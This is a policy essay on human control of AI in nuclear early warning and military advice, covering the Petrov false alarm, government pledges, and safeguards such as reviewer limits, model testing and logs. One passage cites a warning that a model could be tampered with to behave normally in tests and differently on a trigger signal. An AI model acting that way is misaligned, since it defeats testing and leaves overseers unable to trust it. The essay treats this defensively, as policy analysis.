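Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was wrong. Popular accounts often claim that he kept it from them, but according to Podvig, the computer had already sent it up the chain automatically, apparently as far as the General Staff.

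Petrov had several reasons for judging the alarm false. He expected an American attack to involve a massive number of missiles, and *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reports that he decided nobody starts a war with just five. He thought a surprise attack unlikely even in such a tense year. He also knew that the satellite system, which had entered full service only nine months earlier, could give false alarms. Russia Matters adds that ground radars showed no sign of an attack. That was weaker evidence than it sounds, because the radars would also have shown nothing for the first quarter of an hour after a real launch. They gave only about 15 minutes' warning, compared with perhaps 30 from the satellites.

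Petrov put the chance that the warning was real at 50-50, but "didn't want to be the one responsible for starting a third world war" (Shuster, 2017, *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War*). At those odds, reporting an attack was as likely to be correct as reporting a false alarm. He chose by asking which mistake would be worse, which is a matter of judgement, in the sense used earlier, rather than prediction.

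Sunlight probably caused the alarm. Forden and colleagues calculate that the satellite, the American missile field in Montana and the sun were in line when it sounded. High clouds over the field could then have reflected enough light to resemble a rocket's exhaust. The Soviet Union later added a satellite that watched from a different angle, and programmers rewrote the software to filter out such reflections.

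### How much one case can show

The incident was probably less dangerous than its reputation suggests. If the General Staff had believed the alarm, its duty officer would have set up a conference call between the political and military leaders. They could have issued a "preliminary command". This command would have made it physically possible to transmit a launch order, but it was not itself an order to launch. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before the leaders decided whether to launch.

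Podvig concludes that a catastrophe was "extremely unlikely", although the article he co-wrote in 2000 called the incident "all but disastrous". His later view is more convincing because he works through the Soviet procedure step by step. But much of what we know about that procedure comes from memoirs and interviews, and nobody can be sure how leaders would have followed it when they were frightened.

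Petrov's case shows that a person can use knowledge a computer lacks to catch an error in a warning the computer rates as highly reliable. Petrov knew how a nuclear war would probably start and how new the satellites were. One case can't show how often people will do this. Petrov, who had a civilian education, thought his colleagues from military schools would have passed the alarm on as real.

In a less famous malfunction in the mid-1970s, about thirty Soviet missile command centres received an automatic order to go on combat alert. According to Podvig, all but one recognised it as a mistake. That is a good record for people, and a rough guide to how other officers might behave, but one centre obeyed the order, which shows why no single officer should be the only safeguard.

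These cases don't show whether people would recognise a real attack, because there has never been one. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at it would have been right every time so far.

More reliable warning systems could also make officers less likely to question a false alarm the way Petrov did. Podvig finds that Soviet operators dismissed alarms partly because they knew their equipment was unreliable. An officer whose system has been right for twenty years has less reason to doubt it. A better system could therefore give fewer false alarms, but each one could be more dangerous.

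### What governments have promised

Governments' promises of human control differ in how many steps they cover between the warning of an attack and the order to use nuclear weapons. The narrowest is the statement that Presidents Biden and Xi made in Lima on 16 November 2024, which affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It covers only the order, so a machine could produce the warning and every option without breaking it.

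The American statute goes slightly further. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* summarises the policy as also covering how weapon systems function and how forces check that commands are genuine. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped draft the section, explains that the policy allows AI in early warning. The section would be hard to enforce because it is a statement of policy and uses the word "should".

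In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France promised that year to "maintain human control and involvement" for all actions critical to informing and executing their own decisions. These promises also cover advice, since "informing" should include the warning and the list of options. However, "involvement" could mean anything from an independent assessment to an officer watching a screen.

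In October 2024 the Biden administration made the American promise a rule for government agencies. The framework that accompanied its national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, prohibited them from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" for those same actions. President Trump has since rescinded the memorandum. The public text of its replacement, NSPM-11, contains no nuclear provision, but it refers to a classified annex, which may retain the rule. Section 1638 remains law, but it emphasizes carrying out decisions, so it is a poor substitute for a rule about informing them.

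The broadest text is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demands human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. The remaining nuclear weapons states abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026).

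Most of the governments that voted against the resolution accept its principle. They seem willing to adopt it as their own policy but not to let other states supervise it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that American diplomats opposed a related resolution on military AI because it might lead to "a global governance regime". General Assembly resolutions aren't legally binding, and ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes the one on nuclear command and control as limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

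On 19 October 2026 an Indian delegate told the UN that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). In December the parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons warned about AI in early-warning systems as well as in command. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted their conference. Russia seems to have made no pledge as explicit as the American, British or French ones.

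None of these promises includes a way to check compliance. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a rival government can't see whether an officer examined the evidence or just accepted the computer's recommendation.

### When machines supply the warning and the options

*AI In The Line Of Fire* uses an invented scene to show how a human could make the final decision on using a nuclear weapon and still have little real control over it. An AI adviser called Prometheus recommends that a president detonate a tactical nuclear weapon under the sea as a warning to an enemy. It gives the plan a "73.7% projected deterrence effectiveness" and a 14.2% risk of escalation. The president can refuse, but she has heard only a nuclear option, and nobody in the room can say where either number came from.

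Her decision would satisfy the statement by Biden and Xi, but she would have real authority only if some of her information came from a source other than the software. To check the warning, she would need a sensor whose data the software hasn't interpreted, and an officer who has looked at the data before seeing the software's conclusion. For the options, she would need advisers who can add to the list, starting with a plan to wait.

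Waiting should always be on the list of options because it keeps the others open, provided that enough forces would survive an attack. But some governments plan to act sooner. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way. Podvig thinks this may be meant to make attackers uncertain, and that Russia's basic procedures probably haven't changed. If Russia did launch on warning, though, whoever judged the data reliable would largely have made the decision to launch.

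### The case for a limited role

Supporters of a limited role for AI accept that people should give the order to use nuclear weapons. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues that planners should use language models to study escalation. In his example, planners consider destroying a Chinese naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons. A model might give a 68 per cent chance that China responds with large conventional attacks on Guam and Japan, 20 per cent that it does nothing, 10 per cent that it destroys the American base on Guam with a nuclear weapon, and 2 per cent that it strikes Hawaii with one. Commanders would treat this estimate as one input among others. Peters concludes that if models predict such reactions better than people do, it is irresponsible not to use them.

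His argument is weak because it assumes that the risk can be estimated accurately. His invented figures add up to a 12 per cent chance of a nuclear response, which could reasonably be enough to stop the attack. But measuring a risk of that size to within two percentage points would take about 1,000 comparable cases, and there are none. A general's estimate is just as untested, but people are less likely to mistake it for a measurement.

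The list of reactions is more useful than the percentages. A planner who had thought only of conventional retaliation would learn that Guam might be attacked with nuclear weapons, and could spend weeks discussing why with colleagues. But Peters would also let a commander consult the model after a Chinese nuclear strike, to find the response most likely to end the war. This second use is much harder to defend, because there would be little time to question the model's advice, and in simulated crises language models' nuclear advice has varied with the rules of the game and even the language of the question.

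Peters also writes that AI used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated conflicts in a King's College London study. If he means Payne's tournament, he has mistaken nuclear signalling for nuclear use. Correcting this mistake slightly strengthens his argument.

The case for using AI in early warning is stronger. Computers have processed warning data since the Cold War, and the repairs after Petrov's alarm included better software. A system that compared data from several satellites and radars might have rejected the reflections within seconds. Faster processing could also give leaders more time. If software cut the time needed to check a warning from five minutes to one during a missile's thirty-minute flight, the president would have four more minutes to think or to telephone the other side. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that his command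 would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to people.

### The case for keeping AI out of warning and advice

Opponents reply that people can make bad decisions if the information they receive is wrong. Developers would have to train a warning system on simulated attacks and ordinary launches, so they could only guess how it would perform in a real attack. The Soviet engineers had chosen their satellite's viewing angle to reduce interference from sunlight, and that angle helped to cause the alarm. A machine-learning system could fail on an equally unexpected pattern, and its operators might find the error harder to trace. An enemy could also try to deceive or hack the system.

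Faster processing by AI may not give the president more time to decide, because commanders could use the time saved to plan a faster launch. John Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who once ran Project Maven, wrote in 2025 that the risks of greatly speeding up nuclear decisions or reducing human involvement probably outweigh the benefits.

The case for excluding AI is strong for advice during a crisis, because a model with no relevant track record could influence a president who has no time to question it. The case is weaker for warning systems, where a ban on all AI might rule out filters that prevent false alarms. A better rule would let machine-learning software give officers reasons to doubt an alarm but never let it raise their confidence that an attack is real. If the software cast doubt on a real attack, a country with submarines at sea could still retaliate after the strike.

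Governments with more vulnerable forces would find that rule harder to accept. North Korea has a small arsenal, mostly on land, and could lose much of it by waiting. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command of those forces, although it doesn't specify that a machine would launch the strike.

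## Institutional safeguards

American weapons that choose their own targets must pass reviews that aren't required for software that advises commanders. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public text of Directive 3000.09, requires three senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and three to approve it again before units receive it, with exceptions mainly for defences that an operator supervises. Developers must also test the weapon against an enemy who adapts to it, but the directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems". A program that ranks a thousand targets for people to approve therefore doesn't need the senior review that a drone picking one target may need.

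Two proposals would close part of this gap. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision-support systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system. Either change could bring a system like Maven under the directive. Treating targeting software as a weapon wouldn't cover a language model that advises a cabinet on whether to send a convoy, so advice on going to war needs separate rules.

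### What changed in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump replaced NSM-25, President Biden's memorandum on AI in national security, with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum tells agencies to adopt AI faster and gives the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, with a review every year afterwards. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, calls NSM-25 an outdated document that burdened adoption.

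NSM-25 came with a framework that prohibited some uses of AI and required extra checks on others. Some of its rules covered advice. Agencies couldn't circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers. They also couldn't use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people. Trump rescinded this guidance too. EPIC, an American privacy group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 puts no such framework in its place. That is slightly too harsh, because Trump also ordered a new governance policy for national security systems within 90 days. But he asked only that the policy resemble the civilian rules as far as appropriate, so it need not restore the old prohibitions.

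The White House stresses that commanders remain accountable, but NSPM-11 ties that accountability to a narrow set of obligations. It forbids censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, requires respect for civil liberties and privacy, and makes commanders responsible for ensuring that "these obligations are met". That passage doesn't cover a commander who orders a bad strike because of bad advice. The commander would still have to answer under existing military rules, but NSPM-11 adds little to those rules.

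In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), former officials Nguyen and Horowitz judge the change more favourably than EPIC does. Nguyen, once the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, notes that the Biden administration sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing. The new approach moves testing inside the security agencies and makes it a term of the contract. He wants Congress to write the main elements into law. Horowitz sees "more continuity than change", but doubts that people will trust this White House to apply the principles. He is right that the principle of human accountability survived, but the lost prohibitions matter more for advice because they gave analysts specific instructions, which the principle does not.

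The update to Directive 3000.09 was due by 3 September. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described it as pending in July, and the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published it by early December. The Pentagon may have issued the update without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that doctrine foresees systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon is pressing ahead with a new command that Hegseth proposed this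 autumn, so the command may be ready before the public knows which rules it will follow.

Existing commitments have also lacked people to carry them out. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on 14 October that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were still incomplete. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the plan's working council didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials told GAO that other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had got in the way. Filling the seven empty posts would cost very little compared with the systems those staff are supposed to oversee, though the vacancies don't prove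 that any system is unsafe.

### Britain, NATO and the United Nations

Joint Service Publication 936, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, applies to AI throughout British defence, from weapons to software that only advises. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. But it binds only the Ministry of Defence, so it doesn't govern how a prime minister treats a model's advice on going to war.

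NATO's members adopted six principles for using AI in 2021, including lawfulness, accountability, traceability and reliability. The principles also cover advisory software, but NATO leaves each member to apply them. In 2025 the alliance bought its own version of Maven about six months after setting its requirements. That was unusually fast for NATO, so the principles evidently did not delay the purchase.

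Wider agreements are weaker, and support for them has fallen. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action" at the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Seoul. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. In December 2024, the United Nations General Assembly voted 159 to 2 for its first resolution on military AI, which affirmed that international law applies to such systems throughout their life cycle. The United States voted for that resolution but opposed the follow-up resolution a year later. None of these texts is binding, so a government that wants safeguards on AI recommendations will have to write its own.

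### Keeping a second judgement

Council members who read an AI forecast before making their own estimates will tend to stay close to it. Each member should therefore write down an estimate, the main reason for it and a fact that would change it before opening the forecast. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested similar methods in 2021 on 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Participants relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to think first than when the advice simply came with an explanation, but they disliked the methods that worked best.

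The effect may not be as large for ministers' decisions as it was for choosing ingredients, but even a partial effect would help. In the earlier example of software that mistook exercises for invasions, the minister adopted half of the software's 10 errors, and the government acted wrongly in 6 cases out of 100. If recording her view first reduced the share of errors she adopted from half to a quarter, she would adopt 2.5. At her own error rate of 20 per cent, she would make the same mistake in 1.5 of the other 7.5 cases, so the government would act wrongly in 4 cases out of 100.

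This safeguard takes perhaps twenty minutes if the members have already seen some of the evidence. Ministers may defend their first number out of pride, so the chair should ask everyone for a second estimate after the discussion. Over the years, the pairs of estimates would show whether officials improve on the software's advice or make it worse. Yee-Kuang Heng, writing for Erskine's project at the Australian National University (ANU), proposes adding a permanent "challenge function", with staff who question AI-assisted analysis in peacetime so that the habit exists before a crisis.

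Comparing several models guards against the errors of any one of them, but only if they fail in different cases. Suppose two models each misread 10 of 100 past stand-offs, and each case has only two possible readings. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in about one case, so disagreement between them will expose nine of the first model's ten errors. If both are wrong in six cases, disagreement will expose only four. A ministry should therefore choose the second model for how few errors it shares with the first, rather than for its overall score. A statistical model of past crises may complement a language model better than another language model would, because it uses different data and a different method. Maintaining two kinds of system costs more, and staff must report both answers and investigate each disagreement.

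Hidden value judgements need a different remedy, which is to show ministers the options and assumptions without a ranking. Suppose a convoy would be worth 10 units more than an airlift if nobody shoots, and 40 units less if somebody does. The two are equal when

10(1 − p) = 40p,

which gives p = 20 per cent. If the model puts the chance of shooting at exactly 20 per cent, the options are level, but a ranked list still has to put one on top. A better paper would say that the convoy is preferable below 20 per cent, and that the 40 units assume the loss of one tanker and no sailors. A minister who thinks sailors would die can then change the figure. This would counter Erskine's worry that a single output makes a difficult question look settled.

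There is little direct evidence that papers without rankings lead to better decisions. Such papers also take longer to read, and some ministers will ask the official who brings the paper which option is best. The safeguard is practical for a few large decisions but unworkable for a thousand targets a day.

### Limits, tests and records

When a list of targets is long, a government can limit how many recommendations each reviewer handles. American laboratories have a similar limit for smear tests. In 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported that overworked technicians were missing cervical cancers. A law Congress passed the next year led to a limit of 100 slides per technician per day, spread over at least eight hours, which leaves nearly five minutes for each slide.

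If a proper check of a target takes 30 minutes, the equivalent limit is 16 targets per reviewer in an eight-hour shift. The earlier list of 80 targets in two hours would then need 20 reviewers instead of one. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle, but they don't suggest a number. The Pentagon should add one, because an officer under pressure can call almost any amount of checking careful. A limit would require more staff or fewer strikes. It is also crude, since some targets take two minutes to check and others take days.

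Testing a system on invented crises before use can reveal whether it tends to escalate or leave out concessions. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend testing systems under time pressure and in situations prone to escalation. In the simulations, GPT-5.2 was far more likely to reach the nuclear level in games with a deadline, which supports their recommendation. The tests should use the ministry's own instructions and documents, and staff should repeat them whenever the supplier changes the model. Two systems that are cautious alone might also escalate when they interact. Ashley Deeks, in her brief for the ANU project, suggests that close allies test how their systems interact, both as partners and as opponents.

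The United States is building some of the means to do this. Trump ordered a range for testing national security AI and gave agencies 120 days to propose standard testing methods. But Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that someone could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests and differently when a particular signal appears. Even if nobody has tampered with the model, no test can show what the right advice would have been. Testing can also leave a ministry several months behind the newest models. That delay seems acceptable for advice on war, because discovering a new model's faults during a crisis would be worse than using a slightly older model whose faults are known.

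Logs help people find errors afterwards and stop them recurring. CSET recommends that units document flaws in AI systems and mistakes by their users the way they already report accidents. Aviation offers a good precedent. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers about their own mistakes, and the regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. Armed forces would need similar protection for honest mistakes, because without it officers would have good reason not to report them.

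As well as keeping records, somebody must have the job of reading each report and correcting whatever it concerns. The analyst's note about the Minab school reportedly sat in a system separate from the main targeting database. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the Pentagon to keep the reasoning that models write out. That reasoning is worth keeping, but only alongside everything investigators need to rerun the model. A rival who stole detailed logs, however, would learn what the government fears and what it is willing to accept, and officials who dislike leaving a record may move the discussion to the telephone.

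Deeks proposes that governments commit to open reviews of AI errors, modelled on inquiries into civilian casualties. The Pentagon's delay in reporting on Minab suggests that this would be hard to do.

### Responsible officers and reserved decisions

IAPS and CSET both want armed forces to appoint a responsible person, but for different jobs. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would make a specific member of the chain of command accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. CSET proposes a "responsible AI officer" in military units, who would teach colleagues about the systems, report incidents and reduce risks. A government needs both, because a commander who can explain why she ordered a strike may not know that a recent update made the software worse.

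This prevents everyone from assuming that somebody else has checked. But an AI officer who can't suspend a system, or a commander who can't extend a deadline, would mostly serve to take the blame. Another ANU contributor, Mitja Sienknecht, proposes an oversight body of experts in law, ethics and technology to advise on the resort to force. The body would add knowledge, but a committee can dilute responsibility as easily as a machine can, so it should advise a named person and not replace her.

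People should keep making some decisions themselves, however good a system's record is. Jenny Davis, in her brief for the ANU project, would prohibit automating decisions to resort to force and put "experts in the loop", such as senior officers and intelligence specialists. She argues that technicians can't adequately replace these experts. A technician may know that the model has converged but not that the coastal power's admirals always cancel leave in August. Davis would give the experts basic technical training and keep testing their knowledge of their own fields, which is sensible if relying on software erodes skill.

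The rule that people should decide whether to go to war rests on arguments about democratic choice and responsibility, and no experiment can prove it. People will sometimes make worse decisions than a machine would have, and the rule needs an exception for attacks that leave only seconds to respond. A warship's officers may let its software shoot down an incoming missile under rules they have set, but bombing the base that launched the missile should require a political decision. Deeks recommends that leaders give clear instructions about such boundaries in advance. She also thinks rivals may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's, so a state should hesitate to automate unless the machine is more accurate than people.

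### Whether safeguards lose wars

A state without safeguards may act while its opponent is still reviewing what to do. Osonde Osoba, another contributor to the ANU project, describes a hypothetical case in which inefficient review slows a state's decisions enough to weaken deterrence. Suppose a coastal power could seize an island in 48 hours, and its opponent's rules required 72 hours of review before any military response. Those rules would make an attack more attractive, even if each step was sensible.

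The Pentagon has accepted a version of this argument for defences against drones. In September 2026 Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. These rules are reasonable for equipment that shoots down drones, since soldiers may die waiting for it. They would be a poor model for advice on starting a war, because busy officials have an incentive to approve if only refusals need written reasons.

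Most safeguards take little time in a crisis because a ministry can test models, train reviewers and appoint officers in peacetime. Written estimates and a second model add an hour or two, and staff can do much of this work while ships are moving. Osoba's case is a reason to limit review time and decide in advance which defensive steps may proceed without review. In the island example, the opponent could cap its review at 12 hours and let its ships leave port at once.

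Neil Renic, also writing for the ANU project, warns that a system with no slack becomes brittle when conditions change unexpectedly. A rival that removes its own checks saves time but becomes easier to fool, and the time saved is of little use if it attacks the wrong ships. CSET pointed out in an earlier report that insecure or badly trained AI could put false information into decisions and cause inadvertent escalation.

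### When checks become formalities

A more serious objection is that officials will complete every step without thinking. Erskine and Davis expect that organisations relying on AI will allow less time for checks or come to see them as redundant. If the accounts are true, the 20-second reviews that Israeli officers described would have met a rule that a human must approve each target.

Experience with surgical checklists suggests that a safeguard's effect depends on how an organisation adopts it. In 2009 researchers reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent when eight hospitals around the world introduced a safety checklist. Ontario later made such checklists compulsory. The 101 Ontario hospitals in a 2014 study reported that staff nearly always completed the checklist, but deaths fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a change that could have been due to chance. The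 difference between the two results may be because the original hospitals had volunteered and trained their teams, or because of other improvements they made at the time.

Governments therefore need to measure whether a check catches errors, not just whether somebody performed it. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and recording whether the screener notices. A targeting staff could run a similar test, but only in exercises, because false targets must never get into a live list. If trainers add 10 schools and clinics to a list of 200 targets and the reviewers remove 9, the review is working, but if they remove only 2, it is a formality and the commander should allow more time or use fewer recommendations.

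The same method works for strategic advice. Before an exercise, organisers could change one important fact in a paper written by a model, such as the range of a missile, and see whether any council member asks about it. Ministers may resent this, and a prime minister can refuse to take part. But failure in an exercise causes little harm beyond embarrassment, and it shows officials their mistakes quickly, which real crises rarely do.

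### The blockade with safeguards

In the invented crisis, the prime minister must decide about the convoy by the seventh day. Her government could divide the work like this.

| When | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Before any crisis | Defence ministry | Tests its models on invented blockades, sets limits for reviewers and names a responsible AI officer |
| Day 1 | Intelligence analysts | Estimate the chance of shooting from the original reports before they see the model's forecast |
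| Day 2 | Two diplomats and the naval staff | Write down their own options and draft one convoy plan by hand, while software drafts others |
| Day 3 | Responsible AI officer | Runs two unlike models a number of times fixed in advance and reports every answer |
| Day 4 | Security council | Records its own estimates, then reads a paper that shows assumptions and no ranking |
| Days 5 and 6 | Foreign minister and a sceptical admiral | She sounds out the blockading government, and he looks for flaws in the convoy plan |
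| Day 7 | Prime minister | Decides, and signs a page giving her aims and her reasons |
| Afterwards | Parliamentary committee | Examines the logs and questions the people who used them |

These safeguards do not delay the convoy, which can load and assemble while the council deliberates. The analysts and diplomats spend some hours on work that software could have done, and the council has to meet at least twice.

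The plan also covers failures. Suppose that on day 5 the AI officer finds that somebody has planted false shipping data in the system. CSET's earlier report warned that such a discovery could push leaders towards deliberate escalation if they no longer trusted their own capabilities and thought war was close. The officer can withdraw the software's plans, and the council will still have the analysts' first estimates, the diplomats' options and a convoy plan that its author understands.

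If the blockading navy sinks a tanker on day 3, the prime minister may have only an hour to decide how to respond. The escorts can defend themselves under rules the government has already approved. The council should then drop the comparison of models and the long paper, which nobody would have time to use properly. It should keep the written estimates, which take a few minutes, and make sure that a person has proposed at least one option, including a call to the government that ordered the attack.
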